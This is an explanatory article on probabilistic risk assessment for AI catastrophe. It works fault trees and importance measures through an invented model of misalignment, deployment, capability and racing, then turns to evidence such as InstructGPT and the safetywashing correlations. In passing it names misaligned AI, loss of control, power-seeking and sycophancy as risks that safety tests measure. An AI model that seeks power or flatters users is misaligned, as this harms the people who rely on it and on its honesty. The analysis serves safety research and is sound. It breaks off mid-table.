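# Modeling alignment interventions that change AI capability, deployment and competition together

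## What does a quantitative risk model contain, and how does it rank its parts?

A quantitative risk model estimates the probability of a bad outcome by splitting it into smaller events, putting a probability on each, and combining them by the rules of logic. Engineers developed the best-known version, probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), for reactors and spacecraft, because the accidents they feared were too rare to estimate their probability from past cases. AI safety researchers now use the same approach for catastrophes that advanced AI might cause.

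AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. One reason to build a quantitative risk model is to help a funder or laboratory estimate how much a given piece of that work lowers the chance of disaster. This is harder to estimate when a technique that makes a system safer also makes it more capable, more widely deployed or more worth racing for. The standard model contains a tree of events, with the total probability of disaster at the top, and a few importance measures, which are numbers used to rank the events.

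### The parts of a fault tree

The *top event* is the outcome whose probability the model computes, such as damage to a reactor's core or, in the AI example below, a catastrophe from losing control of AI. An analyst works backwards from the top event, looking for what would have to go wrong first, until she reaches *basic events*, to which she is willing to assign probabilities directly. The diagram that joins the basic events to the top event is a *fault tree*.

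Gates do the joining. The output of an AND gate occurs only if every input occurs, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The arithmetic is short when the inputs are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. Ahmad, Murtza and colleagues (2019), in *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving*, give the two formulas:

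AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula goes the long way round. It finds the chance that none of the inputs occurs and subtracts that from 1.

A *minimal cut set* is a group of basic events that is sufficient to cause the top event, but would not be if any one event were removed. Each set is a distinct way the disaster can happen, and a large tree may have very many of them.

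An event tree is related to a fault tree but runs forward, starting with an initiating event and branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. In a factory, the initiating event might be a broken machine. For AI, PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* lists possible initiating events such as a hostile user breaking through a model's restrictions, fine-tuning that changes the model's behaviour, and a sudden jump in capabilities.

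### From reactors to AI

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its landmark Reactor Safety Study in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined these methods, and regulators wrote them into their rules. AI has no settled practice for risk modelling. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to carry out "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the phrase, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

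*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) is the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear method to AI. In its framework, PRA for AI, assessors examine each aspect of a system (what it can do, what it knows, and what its tools and permissions allow) and trace a path from it to some harm to society. They then grade the harm's severity and likelihood in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no record of past failures from which to compute more precise estimates. The framework also departs from the classical fault tree of components. That method suits a power grid, which engineers can divide into generators, lines and breakers whose failure rates they know or can model, but they can't divide a neural network this way. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system can find failure paths that nobody included in the tree.

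*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a broader review by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (December 2025), defines risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how bad each one is. They argue that AI researchers mostly do only one of these. Developers measure what their models can do without tracing how that could lead to harm, while scenario writers don't estimate likelihood or severity. Barrett and Baum's 2017 fault tree of the routes to a catastrophe from artificial superintelligence, for example, lacks such estimates. Exceptions include the models of AI-assisted cyberattacks from SaferAI, where most of the reviewers work. The review also compares five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and finds that all of them combine probabilistic estimates with hard guarantees against events they regard as unacceptable.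 Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but concede that today's opaque models make such guarantees hard to give.

### Five events and one total

The *five-event model* is a fault tree small enough to work by hand. It has two developers of frontier AI, a leader and a rival. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Event | Meaning | Probability |
|---|---|---|
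| M | The leading developer's system is misaligned | 0.20 |
| D | The leader deploys it widely | 0.50 |
| C | Frontier systems are capable of catastrophe | 0.30 |
| R | A rival rushes out an under-tested system | 0.20 |
| N | The rival's system is misaligned | 0.30 |

The top event can happen in two ways. The leader may widely deploy a misaligned system when frontier systems are capable of catastrophe, in which case M, D and C all hold. Or the rival may rush out a misaligned system at such a time, in which case R, N and C all hold. The minimal cut sets are {M, D, C} and {R, N, C}. Without D in the first set, the leader has a dangerous system but has not widely deployed it, which does not cause a catastrophe in this model. With R added, the first set is still sufficient but no longer minimal.

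Both routes need C, so the easiest course is to leave C until last. The leader's half of the story, M and D together, has probability 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The rival's half, R and N together, has probability 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. The chance that at least one half holds comes from the OR formula, and C then multiplies the result:

F = 0.30 × [1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.06)] = 0.30 × 0.154 = 0.0462

The invented world has a 4.6 percent chance of catastrophe.

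Software for real plants usually approximates the answer. It works out the probability of each cut set separately, here 0.030 and 0.018, and then combines them. Adding them gives 0.048, which engineers call the rare-event approximation. Putting them through the OR formula gives 0.0475, the minimal cut set upper bound. The second method is the default in the US regulator's own program, according to its technical manual, NRC's *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE)*. Both figures are slightly high. The sum counts twice the case where both routes are open, and the upper bound treats the two cut sets as independent although they share C. A small overestimate is acceptable when there are thousands of cut sets and an exact answer can be out of reach, but it is unnecessary when there are only two.

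Even the exact figure depends on the five basic events being independent. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), who work on commercial risk software for the nuclear industry, write in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* that this classical assumption is often "a coarse approximation of reality". Jackson and colleagues find that most AI risk models also assume independent parameters, and that few modellers can justify doing so. They note that dropping the assumption means considering ten possible pairwise correlations for five parameters, and forty-five for ten. In the five-event model, M and N are likely candidates for correlation, since two developers may well train their systems in much the same way.

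A more basic objection is that such trees do not suit the subject. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for a method to analyse coding agents at work inside an AI company and chose neither fault trees nor step-by-step probability models. They argue that there is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps, that there have been no past catastrophes, and that tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are still too immature to supply the inputs. Fault trees also trace accidents to the failure of parts, so an analyst can miss dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

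The points about evidence seem right, and they are why the five-event model uses invented numbers. The point about parts is weaker here, because a basic event need not be a broken part. D and R, for example, are decisions that companies make. But the tree cannot represent a gradual loss of control, in which oversight weakens over months and no identifiable event marks the change. These limits make the model poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is still useful for checking reasoning of the form "if these were the probabilities, this event would matter most", which is how importance measures work.

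### Three ways to rank the events

All the standard measures come from recomputing the total. Let F be the base total, 0.0462, F(0) the total when one basic event is impossible, and F(1) the total when that event is certain.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of total risk that disappears if one basic event becomes impossible and nothing else changes:

FV = 1 − F(0) / F

If M becomes impossible, only the rival's route is left, and F(0) = 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.018. The importance of M is then 1 − 0.018/0.0462 = 0.61. D gets the same score, because blocking either event closes the same route. Blocking R or N leaves only the leader's route, which has probability 0.030, so each scores 0.35. C scores 1.00 because both routes require it. The scores add up to nearly 3, rather than 1, because removing any single event from a cut set disables the whole set, so all three events in it get credit for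 the same risk.

A second formula has the same name. It divides the probability of the cut sets that contain the event by the total, which for M gives 0.030/0.0462 = 0.65. The gap between 0.65 and 0.61 comes from the 0.0018 chance that all five events hold at once. In that case, making M impossible would not prevent the catastrophe, because the rival would still cause it. For this reason Bäckström and colleagues recommend the risk-reduction form, which they call Fractional Contribution, for setting priorities. The NRC's program, by contrast, replaced the risk-reduction form with the cut-set form in version 7.27, so a reader who compares two published tables should check which formula each analyst used. All values here use the risk-reduction form.

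*Risk achievement worth* is the factor by which total risk grows if one basic event becomes certain and nothing else changes:

RAW = F(1) / F

If M is certain, the leader's part of the scenario has the probability of D alone, 0.50. The total is then 0.30 × [1 − 0.50 × 0.94] = 0.159, which is 3.44 times the base figure. The NRC manual lists this ratio as the risk increase ratio.

*Birnbaum importance*, which Birnbaum proposed in 1968, is the change in total risk per unit change in one basic event's probability:

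B = F(1) − F(0)

Total risk is 0.159 if M is certain and 0.018 if M is impossible, a difference of 0.141. This difference is the partial derivative of total risk with respect to M's probability. Because the exact total is linear in each probability taken singly, the figure holds for large changes as well as small ones. Cutting M's probability from 0.20 to 0.15 lowers total risk by 0.05 × 0.141, or about 0.007, to 0.039. The figure is also the probability that M decides the outcome, which requires that D and C hold and the rival's half does not (0.50 × 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.141).

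| Event | F(0) | F(1) | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.0180 | 0.1590 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.141 |
| D | 0.0180 | 0.0744 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.056 |
| C | 0 | 0.1540 | 1.00 | 3.33 | 0.154 |
| R | 0.0300 | 0.1110 | 0.35 | 2.40 | 0.081 |
| N | 0.0300 | 0.0840 | 0.35 | 1.82 | 0.054 |

The three columns rank the events differently. M and D have equal Fussell-Vesely scores, but M has two and a half times the Birnbaum importance of D. Lowering M by a percentage point reduces risk in proportion to D, which is 0.50, while lowering D by a point reduces risk in proportion to M, which is only 0.20. A funder who could eliminate either event should be indifferent between them, but one who can lower either by a point should work on M, if a point costs the same for both. Risk achievement worth puts M slightly above C, despite M's lower Birnbaum score, because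 M's probability has further to rise to reach 1, starting from 0.20 rather than C's 0.30.

These differences suit the measures to different jobs. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines risk achievement worth, for choosing what to protect through maintenance and assurance, and risk reduction worth, for choosing what to improve. Risk reduction worth is F/F(0) and ranks events in the same order as Fussell-Vesely. In the five-event model, M's risk achievement worth of 3.44 means that catastrophe would be 3.44 times as likely if the leader's evidence of alignment turned out to be worthless. Birnbaum importance suits partial improvements, which are most of the improvements anyone can make. It also keeps its units, probability of catastrophe per unit of probability. The NRC manual recommends such differences over ratios for comparing one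 plant with another, where the actual level of risk matters.

Nuclear practice mostly uses the first two measures, Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth, and occasionally Birnbaum, according to *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman. The letter quotes thresholds from some applications, where a component is highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth is above 100, or if the two exceed 0.005 and 2.0 respectively. All five events in the table would meet the first criterion, but this reflects the small number of events in the model more than anything about AI. The committee was wary of such cut-offs. It called the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary and preferred, where feasible, to calculate directly how each option changes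 the total risk.

Each figure in the table comes from changing the probability of one basic event and holding the other four at their base values. The 0.61 for M is calculated with D still at 0.50 and R at 0.20, regardless of what made misalignment impossible. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed a similar limit of importance measures, which is that analysts typically compute them for one component at a time, while some decisions affect whole groups. An alignment technique has this kind of group effect when it changes the probabilities of several events together.

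## Why does a one-event ranking mislead when a technique moves several events?

Suppose the leading developer in the five-event model adopts a technique that halves the chance that its system is misaligned, so that M falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If nothing else changes, the total becomes

F = 0.30 × [1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.50) × (1 − 0.06)] = 0.0321

Risk started at 0.0462, so it has dropped by 0.0141, or 31 percent. This is half the 61 percent that Fussell-Vesely importance gives for removing M altogether, as expected, because total risk is linear in each event's probability. The drop of 0.0141 is the technique's *direct effect*, meaning its effect on risk through the event it was designed to change.

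Now suppose the technique has side effects. The leader's managers trust the system more and release it to more customers, which takes D from 0.50 to 0.80. The new training method also makes frontier models better at difficult work, and C goes from 0.30 to 0.36. The rival sees a stronger and more popular product and hurries, so R rises from 0.20 to 0.30. Each of these is a *link*, an assumed influence of the technique on another variable, with a sign and a size. The sizes are as invented as the base probabilities. With all four changes in place,

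F = 0.36 × [1 − (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) × (1 − 0.30 × 0.30)] = 0.36 × 0.1628 = 0.0586

Risk is now 27 percent higher than before anyone used the technique. The technique's *net effect*, which includes the effects through every event it moves, is +0.0124, about as large as its direct effect but opposite in sign.

This can lead a funder to pick the wrong project. Suppose a competing proposal works only on the rival's alignment, lowering N from 0.30 to 0.20 with no side effects. N has a Fussell-Vesely importance of only 0.35, and the proposal reduces risk to 0.0408, so it looks worse than the project with a calculated risk of 0.0321. Once the calculation includes the links, the project aimed at the higher-ranked event turns out to be worse than doing nothing, while the rival-alignment proposal is worth funding.

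### Where the extra risk comes from

The total is the sum of the two pathways minus their overlap.

| Part of the total | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pathway (M, D, C) | 0.0300 | 0.0288 | −4% |
| Rival's pathway (R, N, C) | 0.0180 | 0.0324 | +80% |
| Both at once (subtracted) | 0.0018 | 0.0026 | |
| Total | 0.0462 | 0.0586 | +27% |

A leader that assessed only its own product would find its pathway slightly less likely than before, because wider deployment and greater capability offset nearly all of the benefit of halving M. But the rival's pathway has become more likely, because the technique raised R by half and C by a fifth there without improving the rival's alignment.

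That last assumption may be too pessimistic, since alignment techniques can spread. If the leader publishes its method and the rival adopts it, N falls as well. With N at 0.20 instead of 0.30, total risk is 0.0487, still above the starting point. With N at 0.15, the same halving that the leader achieved, total risk is 0.0437, and the technique is beneficial. Total risk equals its starting level when N is about 0.175, so the rival's misalignment probability has to fall by more than about 42 percent, compared with the leader's 50 percent, for the technique to reduce total risk.

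So whether this technique helps overall depends on how well a rival in a hurry would apply it, and M's importance score does not depend on that. The calculation also holds R at 0.30 while N falls. Publishing the method might make the rival rush less because it has less to catch up on, or rush more because rushing now feels safe.

### The break-even rule

For a single pathway, where the probabilities multiply, there is a simple test. Write m, d and c for the new value of each probability divided by its old value. The pathway's probability changes by the factor m × d × c, so it falls only if

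d × c < 1 / m

The safety gain survives only if the factors by which the other terms rise multiply to less than 1/m, the factor by which M falls. Halving M makes that limit 2. The leader's deployment rises by a factor of 1.6 and capability by 1.2, and 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92, just under the limit. If D had risen to 0.84 instead of 0.80, the product would have been 2.02 and the leader's own pathway would have become more dangerous too.

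Percentage rises compound, so a 60 percent rise and a 20 percent rise combine to a 92 percent rise (1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92). Adding them gives only 80 percent, which makes the total look further than it is from the 100 percent rise needed to cancel a halving.

With several pathways, each one has its own multiplier, and the technique helps if their average is below 1, weighted by how much of the risk each pathway carried at the start. The leader's pathway had 62.5 percent of the summed risk and a multiplier of 0.96. The rival's had 37.5 percent and a multiplier of 1.80. The weighted average is 1.275, an increase of 27.5 percent, close to the exact 26.9. (The small gap is the overlap between the pathways, which the average ignores.)

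The exact formula also gives the amount by which each link, acting alone, could grow before it cancelled the whole direct effect:

| Event | Base probability | Value at which it alone cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | none: even certain deployment only restores the old risk |
| C | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Deployment can at most double, from 0.50 to 1, so by itself it can at most undo a halving of M. Capability is the link to worry about most in this model, because it is in both pathways and a 44 percent rise is enough to undo the halving, whereas R would have to rise by 82 percent.

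### When the one-event ranking is still right

The one-event figure for M is a good guide when the links are weak. The table keeps M at 0.10 and sets each of the three side effects to the same percentage of its strength assumed above.

| Strength of the links | Total risk | Change from 0.0462 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0321 | −0.0141 |
| 10% | 0.0345 | −0.0117 |
| 25% | 0.0382 | −0.0080 |
| 50% | 0.0446 | −0.0016 |
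| 56% | 0.0462 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.0586 | +0.0124 |

If the links are a tenth as strong as assumed, the technique keeps 83 percent of its direct effect, and an analyst who ignored them would do little harm. If they are a quarter as strong, it keeps 57 percent, and the analyst would still get the sign right but could easily rank two projects in the wrong order.

Making the change smaller doesn't necessarily make the one-event ranking reliable. Suppose the leader applies a tenth of the technique and every effect shrinks in proportion, so that M goes to 0.19, D to 0.53, C to 0.306 and R to 0.21. Risk still rises, to 0.0482, because the benefit has shrunk along with the side effects. A small improvement is safe to judge by its direct effect only if the links weaken faster than the benefit does. This may often happen, since a rival probably won't change its schedule over an improvement it can hardly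 detect, but that claim about rivals needs evidence.

Even a correct ranking describes only the situation before the technique is applied. After the full technique, with N back at 0.30, the Fussell-Vesely importance of M and D falls from 0.61 to 0.45, while that of R and N rises from 0.35 to 0.51, so the rival's events now outrank the leader's. M's Birnbaum importance, the change in risk per unit change in M, nearly doubles from 0.141 to 0.262 even as its Fussell-Vesely importance falls, because any remaining misalignment is now in a more capable and more widely used system.

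Fussell-Vesely importance measures an event's share of existing risk, but someone weighing a proposal needs the event's share of the change in risk, as Borgonovo and Smith (2010) explain in *Total Order Reliability in PSA* (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA). Their example is a system that fails when any two of its three components fail, with component failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first component has the lowest Fussell-Vesely importance, 0.39 against 0.69 and 0.80. If all three probabilities rise by 10 percent, it also contributes least to the increase in risk. But if its own probability doubles while the other two still rise by 10 percent, it accounts for 73 percent of the increase. Its Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.39 in both cases because the measure doesn't take the planned changes into account.

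### Why adding up separate effects also fails

An analyst who accepts all this might try a cheap repair. She could run the model four times, changing one probability each time, and add the results:

| Change, made alone | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|
| M from 0.20 to 0.10 | −0.0141 |
| D from 0.50 to 0.80 | +0.0169 |
| C from 0.30 to 0.36 | +0.0092 |
| R from 0.20 to 0.30 | +0.0081 |
| Sum | +0.0202 |

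The true change is +0.0124, so the sum overstates the harm by more than 60 percent. The difference of −0.0078 is the *interaction*, the part of the result that comes from events changing together.

Most of the correction involves M and D. When the analyst raises D alone, M stays at 0.20, so her estimate of the added risk assumes that the widely released system is as likely to be misaligned as the old one. With the technique, it is half as likely. Correcting for this pair lowers the sum by 0.0085. Other pairs raise the sum. For instance, greater capability makes wider deployment more dangerous, which adds 0.0034.

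The error can change the decision. With the three links at half strength, the separate effects add up to +0.0030, which makes the technique look harmful, but the exact calculation gives −0.0016, a modest benefit. In this example, the technique reduces risk until the links reach 56 percent of their assumed strength, but adding the separate effects makes it look harmful once they pass about 41 percent.

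For a model this size, we can change all four numbers at once and recompute, as above. That gives the right total but doesn't show which changes produced it. Reliability engineers have developed several measures to show this, because they often have to judge a new maintenance policy that affects dozens of components.

### Differential importance

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed the *differential importance measure*, or DIM, for changes that affect several basic events. Let Bᵢ be the Birnbaum importance of event i and dxᵢ a small change in its probability. Then

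DIMᵢ = Bᵢ dxᵢ / (B₁ dx₁ + B₂ dx₂ + … + Bₙ dxₙ)

The numerator is the change in risk that comes through event i, and the denominator is the change through all the events together. The scores add up to 1, and the importance of any group of events is the sum of its members' scores. Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and Birnbaum importance are not additive in this way. Borgonovo (2006) explains in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* that Birnbaum importance cannot be extended to a group at all, because it is a partial derivative and describes a change in one variable at a time.

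To use the formula, the analyst must state how much each probability changes, which the older rankings leave implicit. Borgonovo shows that DIM ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance if every probability changes by the same amount, and in the same order as Fussell-Vesely importance if every probability changes by the same percentage. Someone who ranks a proposal's effects by Fussell-Vesely importance is therefore assuming that it changes every probability by the same percentage. That assumption is false for an alignment technique that halves M and raises D by 60 percent.

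For a small dose of the technique, with all its effects in proportion, the scores are:

| Event | DIM |
|---|---|
| M | −0.70 |
| D | +0.84 |
| C | +0.46 |
| R | +0.40 |

The scores sum to 1, and a positive score here means that the event contributes to an increase in risk. Because the scores add, the side effects together score 1.70 and the direct effect scores −0.70, so at the margin the side effects are about two and a half times as strong as the direct effect.

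DIM is built from derivatives, so it leaves out interaction and holds only for small changes. It also breaks down when benefits and harms nearly cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero. M's score is about +36 with the links at 40 percent of their assumed strength and about −49 at 42 percent, because a slight net decrease in risk has become a slight net increase. If benefits and harms balance exactly, the score is undefined. Maintenance engineers seldom have this problem when all the changes they study make things worse, but offsetting effects are the reason for studying alignment techniques this way. It is safer to report the products Bᵢ dxᵢ in units of risk, without the division.

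### Joint importance

Another line of work measures the interaction directly. Borgonovo, in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants*, traces the *joint reliability importance* of two events to papers by Hong and Lie in 1993 and Armstrong in 1995. It is the second derivative of the total with respect to both probabilities, which works out as

J(i, k) = F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) − F(1, 0) + F(0, 0)

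where F(1, 0), for example, is total risk when event i is certain and event k is impossible. A positive value means that each event matters more as the other becomes more likely. A negative value means that it matters less.

In the five-event model, J for M and D is 0.30 − 0.018 − 0.018 + 0.018 = 0.282. Raising D by 0.30 therefore raises the Birnbaum importance of M by 0.30 × 0.282, from 0.141 to 0.226. J for M and R is −0.045. These events belong to different pathways, and the leader's alignment decides whether a catastrophe happens less often when the rival is more likely to cause one.

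Joint importance measures only the interaction between two events, not their individual effects, so it cannot rank them. To combine individual effects with interactions, Zio and Podofillini added pairwise interactions to DIM in 2006, and Do Van and colleagues extended it to larger groups two years later. Both versions lose the additivity that made DIM attractive, and neither established how many orders of interaction an analyst has to include. Borgonovo proved that the series ends. Because the total is linear in each probability, a model with n events has no interaction among more than n of them, and adding up all the terms gives the exact change, however large it is. With four changing probabilities, there are fifteen terms, made up of four individual effects and eleven interactions.

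### Total effects for changes of any size

Fifteen terms are manageable, but the number roughly doubles with each extra event. *Finite-change* measures avoid most of the work by comparing just two complete states, before and after, written x⁰ and x¹. Borgonovo and Smith (2011), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, give each event three numbers:

- Individual effect = F(event i at its new value, the rest at their old values) − F(x⁰)
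- Total effect = F(x¹) − F(event i at its old value, the rest at their new values)
- Interaction effect = total effect − individual effect

An event's individual effect is the change in risk when only that event moves, as calculated earlier. Its total effect is the part of the overall change in risk that would disappear if all the other events moved and this one stayed fixed. Dividing the total effect by the overall change gives the event's *total-order importance*, which equals DIM for very small changes.

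| Event | Individual effect | Interaction effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | −0.01410 | −0.01211 | −0.02621 |
| D | +0.01692 | −0.00709 | +0.00983 |
| C | +0.00924 | +0.00053 | +0.00977 |
| R | +0.00810 | +0.00184 | +0.00994 |

The total effects don't add up to the overall change, because each interaction appears in the total for every event involved in it. Each row therefore has to be read on its own.

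Measured alone, wider deployment looks like by far the most harmful side effect, twice as harmful as the rival's rush, but D, C and R are almost equal in the total column. Preventing any one of them would lower risk from 0.0586 to just under 0.049, which is still above the original 0.0462. Preventing any two would lower it to between 0.038 and 0.041. A policy that only stopped the leader from expanding deployment, the obvious choice from the one-at-a-time figures, would therefore leave risk above its original level.

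M's row is relevant to a dispute over how much of a change in risk to attribute to a technique. If deployment, capability and racing had all gone up while M stayed at 0.20, risk would be 0.0848. Halving M would then lower risk by 0.0262, nearly twice its direct effect. Someone who thinks the market would have pushed D, C and R to their new values anyway should credit the technique with the full 0.0262 reduction. Someone who thinks the technique caused the rises should attribute to it a net increase of 0.0124. They can agree on every number in the model and still disagree about what would have happened without the technique, which no importance measure can settle.

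### A lunar mission

Borgonovo and Smith applied these measures to a full-size risk model that NASA used in planning a crewed lunar mission. The model covered eight phases, from launch to the return to Earth, with 150 fault trees and about 800 basic events. After the software discarded the least likely cut sets, 393 events remained. Borgonovo and Smith moved all 393 inputs together, over ranges that reflected the analysts' uncertainty about each, and split up the resulting change in risk. This took 788 runs of the model and a few seconds on a personal computer.

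For 342 of the 393 events, interaction made up more than a tenth of the total effect. The most important was event 152, whose nature is confidential. Holding it at its old value would have prevented about 35 percent of the increase in risk, yet moving it alone produced only 0.3 percent. A one-at-a-time ranking would have put event 374 first, because that event acts almost entirely alone. A manager with money to protect one event who followed that ranking would have prevented about 17 percent of the increase, roughly half of what protecting event 152 would have prevented.

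Grouping the events into fifteen spacecraft systems gave a similar result. The largest contribution to the change came from the interaction between two systems, one of which contributed little by itself. Keeping either system reliable would have removed the interaction.

They also started with tiny changes and enlarged them until interaction was no longer negligible, which happened at a change of about 0.004 in the average event's probability. That threshold is specific to their model. In the five-event model, applying the technique at a tenth of its full strength changes probabilities by between 0.006 and 0.03, and adding the separate effects is wrong by only about 3 percent. But at full strength, the technique is far beyond the range where adding is safe.

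Unlike the changes in the alignment case, those in the lunar case all made the mission more dangerous, so interaction made the increase larger. When changes have mixed effects, interaction can counteract them, as it does in the five-event model. Borgonovo and Smith show this in a small network with four input probabilities. Raising all four by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.0335, while the individual effects add up to 0.042, or 125 percent of the real change. Lowering all four by 0.1 reverses the individual effects, but their sum is now about 90 percent of the real change. So the effect of withdrawing a package of changes can't be inferred by flipping the sign on the effect of introducing it.

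### How nuclear regulation tests many changes at once

American nuclear regulation has faced a version of this problem. Safety-related equipment at a reactor carries expensive requirements for testing, documentation and quality assurance. Section 50.69 of the federal rules for reactors lets an operator drop many of these requirements for safety-related equipment that turns out to matter little. The operator's risk model helps identify such equipment, mostly through Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth. Each component may look negligible on its own, but the operator will relax the rules for many at once.

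The rule therefore adds a condition on the total. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* requires the operator to show with reasonable confidence that any resulting increases in the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity are small. The evaluation must include common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several components.

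The Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), which NRC staff accepted in a trial regulatory guide, sets out the industry's method for meeting this condition. It includes an extra step because the importance measures come from looking at components individually, and a change in the performance of some can alter the importance of others, as in the five-event model. The analyst multiplies the failure probabilities of all components in the low-significance class at the same time by a common factor, for example 3 to 5, and recomputes total risk. She does this for each plant system and again for all the systems categorised so far. If the increase exceeds the NRC's limits, the plant may have to lower the Fussell-Vesely threshold, for example to 0.0025, which moves some components back into the protected class.

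The five-event model shows why the joint run is necessary. Tripling R alone adds 0.0324 to total risk, and so does tripling N alone. Tripling both adds 0.1296, twice the sum of the separate increases, because the model multiplies the two events' probabilities within one pathway.

According to an NRC meeting record, the agency's advisory committee found the case for a factor of five in an earlier draft weak and asked for a better one. Under the published guideline, the factor must not push risk past the regulator's limits, and the plant's monitoring must be able to detect a deterioration of that size. On its own, the first condition seems circular, because a test proves little if its multiplier is chosen so that the plant passes. But the Code of Federal Regulations also requires operators to compare the failure data they collect with the values used in the test and make adjustments if performance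 approaches them. The factor then works as an alarm level, and the test shows that the plant would still be within its limits when the alarm went off.

An AI developer could borrow the joint run and the later check against data, but the common multiplier is harder to transfer. The Nuclear Energy Institute considers it exceedingly unlikely that a large group of components would deteriorate at once, so its test is a deliberately pessimistic case in which everything gets worse by the same factor. With an alignment technique, several events moving together may be the ordinary result of success, and they move by different amounts and in different directions, so an analyst has to estimate each link separately. In the five-event model, the technique lowers risk when the links are at half strength but raises it when they are at full strength.

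## What evidence is there that alignment work changes capability, deployment and racing?

In the five-event model, whether the technique does more good than harm depends on the sizes of its links to capability, deployment and racing. These sizes are invented, and an analyst needs evidence of each link's sign and size to replace them.

The evidence comes from test scores before and after training, the decisions of a few companies, and a game that volunteers played for money. An ideal experiment would give an alignment technique to some laboratories, withhold it from others, and track what they and their rivals released, but nobody is likely to run it.

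### Capability: side effects in both directions

Training a model to be safer can also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, called this side effect a *capabilities externality* and asked researchers to report it. For example, users prefer smarter models, so training a model to produce what users prefer partly trains it to be smarter. Improving a model's truthfulness can also make it more capable, if the researcher does it by making the model more accurate rather than more honest. Capability can improve safety too, because an agent that understands the world better can do more and is less likely to cause damage by accident.

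Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general abilities, such as accuracy at recognising images or scores in Atari games. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate models also detect anomalies better, so a researcher can improve detection just by building a more accurate classifier. Other methods improve detection without changing accuracy much, and these are the ones that clearly improve the balance between safety and capability.

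Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of people already work on capability, so safety researchers can wait for the results. This answer complicates their own proposal, because if others would soon make the same advance anyway, a capability side effect only brings it forward a little and adds less to C than the test scores suggest.

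The best-known early measurement came from OpenAI in the same year. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and to rank the model's outputs. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 further using those predictions as a reward.

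The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. But scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing some of the original training objective back in, without making the outputs less popular.

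So the same training produced a loss or a gain depending on the measure. In the five-event model, the gain probably matters more for D and R than for C. The contractors liked InstructGPT because it did what they asked, which gives customers a good reason to buy it and rivals a good reason to hurry. Their preference is weaker evidence that InstructGPT could do anything GPT-3 could not, although following instructions does make a model's existing abilities easier to use, including for harm.

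### When a safety score is a capability score

An analyst also has to know whether the measured improvement in alignment is real. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They ran 26 chat models through a dozen capability tests and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test.

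| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Scalable oversight, through questions on long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

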